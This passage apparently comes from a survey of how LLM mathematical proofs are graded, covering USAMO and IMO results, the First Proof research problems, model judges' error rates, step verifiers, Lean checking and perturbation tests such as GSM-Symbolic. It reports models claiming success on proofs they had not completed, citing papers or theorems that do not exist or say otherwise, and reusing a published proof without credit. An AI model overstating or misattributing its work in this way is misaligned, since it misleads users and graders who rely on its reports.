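Several faults recurred in the solutions. o3-mini often dismissed essential steps as "trivial". Models checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general. In all four of its attempts at problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the graders could not find. Almost every solution also ended with a claim of success, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it had no rigorous proof.

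Many models put an answer in a box even when the problem asked only for a proof. On problem 5, QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition and then boxed the number 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxing to reinforcement learning that rewards a clearly marked final answer.

The next big test was the IMO in July 2025. Balunovic and colleagues had two judges mark each solution, and the top models scored just under 40%. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four answer-only contests from the same year. Some unreleased systems did much better at the IMO, reaching gold-medal level. Epoch AI, a research group, noted that these experimental models had all solved, on their only attempt, three problems of a difficulty at which public models were still unreliable. Those results are harder to interpret because companies chose whether to announce them. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*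 points out that no formal rules governed AI participation, while human contestants' marks are published even if they score zero.

### A year later

GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the USAMO of March 2026, and GPT-5.5, which came out after the contest, scored 98.2%. Both results come from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena's growth into a platform covering many kinds of mathematics. MathArena had changed its grading method by then, and a jury of three models did the first round of marking.

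Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from reference solutions, and the researchers substantially rewrote most of the schemes because some excluded minor variations on valid approaches. Gemini also put every solution into a standard format so that style would influence the judges less. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked each solution separately, with the ability to run code to check calculations. If their marks were close, the lowest mark counted, since model judges tend to be generous. Otherwise, each judge saw all three evaluations and marked the solution again, and the lowest new mark counted. Finally, the researchers reviewed every solution by hand.

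| Who marked | Proofs by GPT-5.4 | Proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, then human review | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Jury | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |

Human review moved these totals by at most 0.6 percentage points, or one point out of the 168 available over four runs. A year earlier, model judges had been unreliable. When Petrov and colleagues tried three of them on the 2025 solutions, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while the human graders gave them 0.9. Another judge, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

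The agreement in 2026 is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers could see the judges' explanations and so their marks weren't independent. On the two geometry problems, where many models had produced pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the judges had found all the relevant errors and mainly checked that they had penalised them consistently. A mistake that all three judges missed could therefore have gone unnoticed. But it would take a very large number of such mistakes to bring the 95% score close to the 2025 scores.

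Graders outside the group also provide support. The organisers of the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, marked AI solutions with the same graders and marking schemes they used for students. The graders knew the solutions came from AI, but not from which model. A DeepSeek model, running in a harness DeepSeek had designed for proofs, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

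The gap that *Proof or Bluff?* made famous has therefore largely closed on competition problems, at least for the best models, though by spring 2026 it had not closed for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MathArena's answer-only contests, four points behind GPT-5.4, but trailed it by 48 points on the USAMO. Six problems are too few for an exact ranking, but a difference that large is unlikely to be noise, and it could not have been predicted from the answer-only scores.

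An olympiad problem is also guaranteed to have a proof. MathArena's BrokenArXiv test removes this guarantee by altering results from recent research papers so that they are false but plausible, then asking the model to prove them. A model earns credit if it recognises that the statement is false or says that it has no proof. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7%, GPT-5.4 37.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. The prompt makes failure more likely because it asks for a proof without mentioning that the statement might be false, but researchers often don't know whether a statement they want to prove is true. GPT-5.4 could write nearly perfect olympiad proofs but still produced bogus proofs of false statements.

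### Right answers without complete proofs

Some of the same researchers later studied what else distinguishes one solution from another. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) gave models 382 contest problems with known answers and required a complete written proof for each. A model judge first compares the final answer with the known one, then checks that every step follows from the problem statement, an earlier step or a standard fact. A solution that reaches the right answer by luck or omits part of the justification fails the second check and counts as wrong.

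This filter was right on 93.5% of 200 sampled solutions, judged against GPT-5.4's verdicts on the full proofs, with the researchers settling any disagreements by hand. That is accurate enough for comparing models, but not for measuring how common correct solutions with unsound reasoning are if they make up only a few percent of the total, because the filter's errors would outnumber them.

The study then compares the style of the solutions that pass, using five measures:

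- Conciseness: a strong model shortens the proof as far as it can without changing the argument. A 350-word proof that shrinks to 100 words gets a ratio of 3.5.
- Computational ease: how far the proof avoids long calculations and case checks.
- Cognitive simplicity: how easy the argument is to follow.
- Diversity: how many different techniques a model uses over four attempts. The measure is entropy, which is 0 if four correct solutions share one technique and ln 4, about 1.39, if each uses a different one.
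- Adaptivity: whether the model can solve the problem by a technique that the user asks for.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise and least computation-heavy proofs, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the most adaptive. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. Most of the style measures correlated only weakly with accuracy. Prompting could change the style of individual proofs, but it often somewhat reduced accuracy. Most of the measures have no best value, since a novice may want detail that an expert finds tedious. Style still affects soundness indirectly, because long or calculation-heavy proofs take more work to check, as the USAMO geometry solutions showed.

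### Research problems: First Proof

Contest problems have short solutions and resemble earlier contest problems, so success on them is weak evidence that a model can do research. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests models on questions that came up in its contributors' own work and have no published proofs. According to Nature, its second batch, in June 2026, was the first test to combine research-level problems absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

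For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians in fields from computability theory to stochastic differential equations contributed ten problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. They tried the problems on several public models beforehand, and none solved any of them. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this screening lowered the scores by design.

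The organisers ran four systems themselves, without human help and with a 24-hour limit. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were university harnesses that call public models many times to write and check a proof. Two or three of the thirty expert referees read each solution without knowing which system had produced it.

The referees used four grades similar to those of a mathematics journal. "Essentially flawless" meant that any objections were stylistic, and "minor revisions" meant a few errors that were easy to correct. A solution that needed "major revisions" had a flaw that would take significant work to fix, and a rejected one followed a strategy with no clear way to save it. In borderline cases, the organisers told referees to count a revision as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the gap without checking the correction.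 The top two grades counted as a pass, and bad writing or missing citations could not make a correct proof fail.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

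Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil submitted nothing on one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service, and technical faults also disrupted Momus. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness relied mainly on the same model as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so most of the extra money went on repeated attempts and checks. With this extra spending, ProofCouncil got one more pass than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the UCLA harness got no more.

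Among the best work was ProofCouncil's correct proof for a problem about a randomly perturbed heat equation. It differed from the human proof and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. By contrast, no system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry, although ProofCouncil alone spent $951 on it.

The failures closely resembled those of 2025. Solutions tended to treat routine steps in detail and hurry over the hardest one, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. On the metric geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem practically identical to the one it had to prove, which made the rest of the proof trivial. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, who had never stated it. On the heat equation problem, it cited a result as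 true everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, an error the organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof without properly crediting it, and two of them kept its labels B, T, D and H. However, some rejected solutions stated openly that they were incomplete, which hardly ever happened on the 2025 USAMO.

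One problem was to determine whether a certain symmetry exists for a class of geometric objects. Three of the four systems correctly concluded that it does, but none of their proofs passed. Graders who checked only the yes-or-no answer would have marked all three correct.

First Proof planned to create, test and grade a third batch between August and October 2026, using a similar process.

### The limits of human grading

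These results come from very few problems. The USAMO has six, so each is worth 17 percentage points, and Petrov and colleagues could separate the top four models of 2025 from most of the others but could not rank the models within either group. First Proof had ten problems, chosen partly for their difficulty, so its pass rate does not estimate how often models succeed on research questions in general.

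Adding problems takes a lot of expert work. First Proof needed thirty specialists and a two-day meeting at Harvard to grade 39 solutions. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Abouzaid regarded the difficulty of checking the solutions as one of the main findings. Another organiser, Lauren Williams, told Howlett that grading AI solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task" (*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, 2026).

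Experts also disagree, and sometimes change their minds. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and had two experts mark them independently. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. Neither was much stricter than the other on average, so their disagreements matter more for a single proof than for a model's total. The experts agreed with each other better than any of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert marks. This result is less favourable to model judges than MathArena's, perhaps because the researchers designed the errors to be subtle and the experts did not use the models' explanations when marking.

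On research problems, the disagreement can be about whether a proof works at all. OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof's first, less formal batch in February 2026. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts later found an error in an attempt the company had been confident about. In the second batch, the referees debated whether to reject one solution or ask for major revisions, because it relied on a claim that they thought was probably true but could not easily prove.

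### Proofs that a computer has checked

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so no human grader is needed to find the errors. A model that can run Lean while it works can use the results to retry the steps that fail. Making many mistakes then adds time and expense, but the finished proof can still be sound throughout. Finishing a proof was still hard in May 2026, when *Beyond Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 17% on MathArena's test of research-level proofs in Lean, where a single problem may take thousands of lines.

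## Software that checks each step

Expert grading of the kind First Proof used takes too much time for a benchmark with hundreds of problems and dozens of models, so researchers automate step-level grading in two ways. In the first, a model judge reads the solution as ordinary prose and decides whether each step holds. It can grade anything a person could, but it makes mistakes. In the second, the solver writes its argument in a formal language that a proof checker such as Lean can verify. The checker almost never accepts a bad proof, but it rejects good arguments that break the rules of the notation. It also certifies only the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem.

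### Inequalities with five judges

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, used model judges to measure how many correct answers were reached through sound reasoning. Inequality problems normally require a proof, so there is no final answer to check against a key. Their benchmark, IneqMath, therefore turns each problem into one of two types of question. For example, a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b. In bound estimation, the model has to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds. In relation prediction, it has to choose the sign that belongs between a + b and 2√(ab). Olympiad medallists wrote the 200 test problems, of which 96 are bound estimation and 104 are relation prediction.

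A model can often answer either type without a proof. One of the training problems asks for the largest C such that

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C

for all real a, b and c. The three variables play the same role, so it is natural to guess that the left side is smallest when they are equal. Setting all three to 1/2 gives 3√2/2, which is the right answer. A proof has to cover every other combination as well, which the reference solution does with Minkowski's inequality, a general form of the triangle inequality.

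A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five model judges. Sheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 80 solutions.

| Judge | What it checks | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Whether the answer equals the key, even if written differently | 100% |
| Toy case | Whether a general claim rests only on particular numbers | 91% |
| Logical gap | Whether steps are missing or claims lack support | 96% |
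| Numerical approximation | Whether a rounded value, such as 1.414 for √2, stands in for an exact one | 96% |
| Numerical computation | Whether the arithmetic is right, which it tests by running code | 71% |

Across the 29 models tested, most of the right answers failed at least one step judge. The table shows five of those models and one later result.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and passes all step judges | Share of right answers that fail |
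|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 92% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 66.5% | 47.0% | 29% |

On average, the judges found logical gaps in 85% of solutions, generalisation from toy cases in 60%, improper rounding in 27% and miscalculation in 7%. The USAMO graders of the same year had also found that models calculated well but justified their reasoning poorly. If the judges are right, these figures put g, the chance that an unsound solution still reaches the right answer, at about 0.70 for Grok 3 mini and 0.37 for GPT-5. Both are far higher than blind guessing could achieve on these questions.

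Some of the low scores come from a limit of 10,000 tokens per answer, though allowing longer answers helps only some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6% overall in the main test but 43% in a later experiment on 40 of the problems. o3 levelled off at around 31% with a higher limit, and o1 stayed at 8% whether it had 5,000 tokens or 40,000.

Sheng and colleagues also found that larger models gave more right answers, but the share of solutions that passed every judge hardly rose, so the gap between answers and reasoning grew with size. Later results don't continue that trend. GPT-5, with a limit of 30,000 tokens, ranks first on the leaderboard hosted by AI4Math. It gave slightly fewer right answers than Grok 3 mini, but nearly eight times as many of its solutions passed all the judges. The gap remains wide on harder material. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level proofs, GPT-5.4 scored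 75% on the final-answer portion but gave complete solutions to only 49% of the problems.

### Proofs that a program can check

When a proof checker grades the steps, the result doesn't depend on a judge's accuracy. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduces ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them or fill in missing parts. Most of the proofs are in a small language for natural deduction, a system in which each line is an assumption or follows from earlier lines by a named rule. For example, to show that "if A then C" follows from "if A then B" and "if B then C", a model can assume A, derive B and then C, and close the assumption. If a model only had to answer yes or no to whether the conclusion follows, it could score 50% by guessing.

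The whole language fits in a short prompt, so a model doesn't need to have learned it in training. Because the symbols have no meaning outside the problem, a model can't recall a theorem instead of reasoning. The checker ignores small slips in notation and reports the first substantive error, whereas a strict checker would give a score of zero for either a missing bracket or a false inference.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou compared scores on one of the easier proof-writing tasks with scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems with short answers.

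| Model | MATH-500, answers only | ProofGrid, complete proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

The two tests differ in subject and difficulty, so the 53-point drop for GPT-4.1 does not measure how many of its right answers rested on unsound reasoning. Still, the model that wrote the best proofs shows no drop, which fits the IneqMath results for GPT-5 better than the earlier trend with model size. But a high answer score alone does not identify such a model. For example, o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME but only 6% on a harder ProofGrid task, where o3 scored 22%. Leading models now do well on several of the basic ProofGrid tasks but are still far from solving the hardest ones.

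In many failures, the model had a good strategy for the proof but made a false inference while carrying it out. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often recognised the same inference as invalid when shown it on its own, an inconsistency they call epistemic instability. This suggests that a second look could catch some errors, though one round of self-criticism raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on IneqMath only from 43% to 48%.

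Formal checking is harder to use on ordinary mathematics, where a model has to master a much larger language. In *FormalProofBench*, Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models for graduate-level proofs in Lean, and the best model succeeded on 33.5%. This score does not separate failures to find a proof from failures to write it in Lean. Formal evidence can also help a judge that reads prose. When *FaithSieve* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 such evidence, the model correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in 81% of olympiad-style proofs, up from 72% without it.

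### Finding the first wrong step

Most benchmarks still depend on judges that read prose, so researchers have built tests for the judges. In ProcessBench, an influential early test from late 2024, a judge reads a worked solution and must identify the earliest wrong step or state that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a judge that never finds an error scores zero, however well it does on the sound ones.

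The problems in ProcessBench ranged from grade-school to olympiad level, but only about 10% were open-ended, and the solutions came from models that are weak by current standards. For harder material, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems. Annotators, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, marked all 1,860 steps with the official solutions at hand, and other people then reviewed the marks in three rounds. A step counted as wrong if it was false or cited a result without enough support. By this standard, 58% of steps were right. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right, roughly as the compounding model predicts.

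Models did far worse at checking steps on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained specifically to score steps, fell from 78 to 37, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58 to 2.5. GPT-5 did best on Hard2Verify with 70, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 52 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 39. When the models had to label every step instead of just naming the first wrong one, GPT-5 rose to 76 and Gemini to 63, but some weaker models got worse.

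The weaker judges failed because they called almost everything correct. The published averages for single steps imply that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 56% of the wrong steps and GPT-4.1 about 86%, while both rejected only 2% or 3% of the right ones. Longer reasoning helped one small judge, whose score on the step-labelling task rose from 60 to 71 at its highest reasoning setting. A majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments barely helped, probably because a judge tends to miss the same mistakes each time.

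These figures depend heavily on how annotators mark the steps after a mistake. Suppose a ten-step proof goes wrong at step 3, and every later step follows validly from step 3. A teacher who allows for carried-forward errors would mark only step 3 wrong, making the solution 90% right. Pandit and colleagues marked any step that derives from a mistake as wrong, which would make the same solution 20% right. In the payroll example from the first section, their rule would also mark the final addition wrong, even though 440 + 540 is 980. Neither rule is obviously better. Allowing for carried-forward errors measures how reliably a model takes each step, while the stricter rule measures how much of the solution a reader can use. Both require the grader to work out which later steps depend on the mistake, and proofs in prose often leave that unclear.

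Scoring only the first error avoids this difficulty but creates another. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, point out that the first error may be an easily fixed slip in notation, while the error that ruins the proof comes much later. Under a first-error rule, a judge that overlooked the slip but found the real flaw would get no credit. Their experts therefore read each proof to the end and labelled errors as fatal or recoverable.

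### False accepts and false rejects

Three studies from 2026 measured how often model judges pass bad proofs and fail good ones. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison with human graders, had five models attempt 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs and passed 67.7% of them. Seven model judges, including one of the five models that wrote them, graded the same proofs using rubrics the experts had refined.

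DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, passing 72.2% of the proofs, but the agreement is misleading. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. Out of every 100 proofs, it wrongly passed about 13 and wrongly failed about 8. These errors partly cancelled, as errors can in a flawed solution that reaches the right answer, so its pass rate was only 4.5 points too high even though it misgraded about 21% of the proofs.

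More detailed instructions made little difference. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' marks at 0.69 under a general rubric and 0.67 under a stricter one. Two of the judges also tended to give higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

Kong and colleagues had language models judge 888 expert-labelled proofs, chosen partly because models found them hard to judge. GPT-5.5 rejected 21% of the valid proofs, nearly always because it was too strict and treated customary omissions, equivalent wordings or harmless notation as real faults. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 4% of the valid proofs but accepted 62% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55% of them for a reason that matched the experts' analysis.

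Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three cheap models judge 1,000 olympiad proofs, each with a reference solution. When a proof passed only if all three accepted it, the result differed from the human verdict in 121 cases. The models passed 45 proofs that people had failed and failed 76 that people had passed. Because people had failed about two thirds of the proofs, the models passed 7% of those people had failed and failed 22% of those people had passed. Requiring only two votes out of three reverses this imbalance.

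The table brings the rates together. Some of them are calculated from other published figures.

| Study | Judge | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues, single steps | Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 2% |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 12% |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Pro | 38% | 9% |
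| Kong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 4% |
| Kong and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29% | 22% |
| Kong and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 27% | 21% |
| Grayzel | Three cheap models, majority | 16% | 9% |
| Grayzel | Three cheap models, unanimous | 7% | 22% |

Judges can't be ranked across studies from the table, because the proofs and the help each judge received differ. The cheap models probably look good because they could compare each proof with a reference solution. MathArena's jury, which came within a point of the human totals on the 2026 USAMO, also had marking schemes for every problem.

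Human grades aren't a perfect standard either. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 of the 121 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades, and its grade agreed with the human's 22 times and with the cheap models' 18 times. Many disputes were about conventions, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Humans had given 32 of the 45 wrongly passed proofs a 4 or 5 out of 7, marks that the judges' four-value scale did not include.

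### How the judge changes the gap

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly, and 60 of those answers rest on sound reasoning. The true gap between answers and reasoning is then 20 points. The next table shows what two judges with the error rates measured by Kong and colleagues would report in this case, and if all 80 solutions were sound.

| Judge | Solutions passed if 60 are sound | Reported gap | Solutions passed if all 80 are sound | Reported gap |
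|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Lenient (Claude Opus 4.8's rates) | 70 | 10 | 77 | 3 |
| Pedantic (GPT-5.5's rates) | 53 | 27 | 63 | 17 |

The lenient judge misses half of the flawed model's true gap, and the pedantic judge produces a 17-point gap for a flawless model, which has no gap. That false gap is closer to the flawed model's true gap than the lenient judge's measurement is. A gap measured by a model judge therefore means little unless the judge's two error rates are known.

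Leniency can also distort comparisons between models. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory, GPT-4o as judge gave GPT-5 82% and human experts gave it 81%. But the judge gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 36% and the experts gave it only 21%, so the judge's errors favored the weaker model. Gonzalez and colleagues found a similar pattern across fields. Some judges inflated marks most in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27% of the problems, compared with all of those on ordinary differential equations. In complex analysis, however, several judges were harsher than the experts, who accepted steps that specialists take for granted.

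The early collapse on IneqMath is too large for judge error to explain plausibly. Grok 3 mini failed the toy-case judge on 76% of problems, the logical-gap judge on about 80% and the approximation judge on 46%, so the result doesn't depend on any one judge. GPT-5's smaller gap is less certain, because it passed three of the step judges at least 93% of the time but the logical-gap judge only 69%. Most of its gap therefore depends on how much detail one judge requires, and Sheng and colleagues validated that judge before GPT-5 came out.

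The proof-writing scores in *AdvancedMathBench* raise the opposite problem, because a strict judge may make them too low. GPT-5.5 scored 64.5% on 200 undergraduate problems and 48.9% on 45 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Kong and colleagues produced these scores with a judge they had trained on about 2,000 expert annotations. It reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if every reading does. On 94 held-out proofs, it accepted 15% of the invalid ones and rejected 21% of the valid ones. If P is the reported score, a the false-accept rate and b the false-reject rate, the share of proofs that are really valid is:

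(P − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.15 and b = 0.206, GPT-5.5's scores become about 77% and 53%. The correction is rough because 94 proofs give imprecise rates and the judge may do better on proofs not selected for difficulty. Still, the uncertainty about the judge is larger than many differences between leading models. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 trailed GPT-5.5 by 5.5 points on the undergraduate problems.

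Skill at writing proofs is also a poor guide to skill at judging them. On 31 qualifying-exam problems that appeared in both halves of *AdvancedMathBench*, models that wrote better proofs were usually better at rejecting bad ones (rank correlation 0.78). But they were often stricter with good proofs too, so the correlation between proof-writing skill and overall judging skill was only 0.21.

### What step checking costs

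Human labels are the most expensive part. Labeling 200 solutions for Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours each. Model judges are far cheaper. In May 2026, Grayzel paid $0.16 per proof for Claude Opus 4.7 and $0.0016 for GPT-OSS-120B. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail verdict at least about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did. This hundredfold difference in price could determine whether a laboratory can afford to reward sound steps in training.

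Checking each step takes more computation than grading a proof as a whole. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that rewrites a model's solution as small steps, each with a stated justification. Judges check the steps, and the system either certifies the answer or declines to give one. With small open models, the system used about 8.5 times as many output tokens per problem as solving it once, and 19 times as many tokens in total.

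Certified answers were right much more often, but the system declined or crashed on many problems that the model had solved correctly. The table gives results per 100 problems for the system's strongest configuration. The last column, which ignores the computation required, shows how harmful a wrong answer must be, relative to the value of a right one, before it is better to use only certified answers.

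| Test | Give every answer | Give only certified answers | Break-even harm of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 56 right, 44 wrong | 31 right, 4 wrong | 0.65 |
| AIME 2025 | 49 right, 51 wrong | 20 right, 1 wrong | 0.58 |
| MATH-500 | 97 right, 3 wrong | 85 right, 1 wrong | About 6 |

On GPQA and the AIME, where the model was wrong about half the time, checking is worthwhile even if the harm from a wrong answer is somewhat smaller than the benefit of a right one. On MATH-500, where the model was nearly always right, checking is worthwhile only if the harm is at least about six times the benefit. The AIME result is based on only 19 certified answers.

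Comparing repeated answers is an alternative to step checking that can take less computation. Gupta and colleagues had the model answer each GPQA question eight times, which took about as many output tokens as the verifier, and kept the answers on which the attempts agreed most. This vote selected 35 answers, of which 83% were right, compared with 88% of the answers the verifier certified. The 95% interval for the verifier's advantage runs from −8 to +19 points, so the experiment doesn't show which method is more accurate. Thirty attempts per question, which took about 1.6 times the verifier's total tokens, gave 93% accuracy on 41% of the questions.

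Many of the refusals occurred because the system failed to put the solution into a valid form, not because the reasoning was faulty. In a diagnostic run on 100 problems with a weaker configuration, 12 attempts crashed, and 52 of the other 88 failed in this way and were never sent to a judge. A better rewriting stage might therefore recover some of the lost answers even with the same judges.

Voting selects an answer but doesn't check the argument for it, so it can't replace step checking for someone who needs a proof. The certified arguments weren't dependable either. Another language model audited all 105 certified GPQA solutions without the answer key. It rejected the arguments in 25 solutions that had the right answer. No human expert has settled which of those rejections were correct.

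## Experiments that alter the problem, the reasoning or the training

Graders and step checkers can count solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning, but the count doesn't explain why they occur. The model may have remembered the answer, guessed it, found it by a shortcut, or settled on it first and written the reasoning afterwards. Training that rewards only right answers could encourage any of these habits. To tell them apart, researchers change one aspect of the problem, the reasoning or the training, and check whether the answers or steps change as they would expect from the suspected cause.

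| Suspected cause | What researchers change | What they expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | The wording or facts of the problem | Accuracy falls |
| Guess | They also ask the reversed question | The two answers contradict each other |
| Shortcut | They add an irrelevant detail, or a tool that makes a shortcut easy | The answer follows the detail, or steps go missing |
| Reasoning written afterwards | They cut off or disturb the working | The answer stays the same |
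| Reward for answers only | They reward good steps instead | Steps improve more than answers |

### Memorised answers

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as reproducing previously seen text almost word for word, which typically works only if the wording has barely changed. Benchmarks that have been public for years are especially vulnerable to it. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested four small open models for signs of leaked test questions, with an older model, Pythia-1.4B, for comparison. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Falcon3-3B had a contamination score of 78.1% and Pythia 1.3%. After a minimal change to the text of the problems, every model's contamination score was 0%.

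These scores are strong evidence that the problems were in the training text. They don't show how many answers came from memory, because a model can recognise a problem and still work out the answer.

*MemoReason* (2026) tests models on questions that require reasoning about a document, then replaces the real names in the document with fictitious ones. All nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious version when the replacement changed the right answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. The models therefore seem to rely partly on what they remember about the real subjects, even when they are given the document. But the losses were moderate. On arithmetic questions, for example, six models had significant drops of 4.7% to 7.2%, so memory can't account for most of their right answers.

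### GSM-Symbolic and the irrelevant kiwis

In the best-known experiment with altered problems, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the rest are bouncy balls. The task is to find the number of balls, which is 14. A model that understands the problem should also solve it with other numbers.

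Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than on a typical set of variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, the strongest ordinary model in the study, but larger for several smaller models.

A separate test added a detail that looked relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the test, accuracy fell substantially for every model, by as much as 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were not reasoning formally and were probably imitating solution steps from their training data.

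The kiwi problem shows how a model can score well by using a shortcut. In most school problems every number matters, so the rule "turn each number into an operation" can work. Final-answer grading can't detect that the rule is unsound until a problem contains a number that should be ignored.

Critics soon questioned both results. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* pointed out that even a model with perfect understanding would score differently on different versions of the questions if it sometimes made arithmetic slips. The new numbers were also harder. The toy template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can't generate the original total of 62. The critics estimated that Phi-3.5-mini had an 87% chance of getting all three sums right with numbers close to the original and an 82% chance with the template's numbers. That difference is most of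 the 5.9 points the model had lost overall, although the estimate comes from a single template.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and accounted for differences in problem difficulty. Only eight models performed significantly differently on the variants than on the originals. The variants generally contained larger numbers, and adjusting for this left only four of those differences significant. However, a non-significant result is only weak evidence of no effect, because there are just 100 original problems to compare with.

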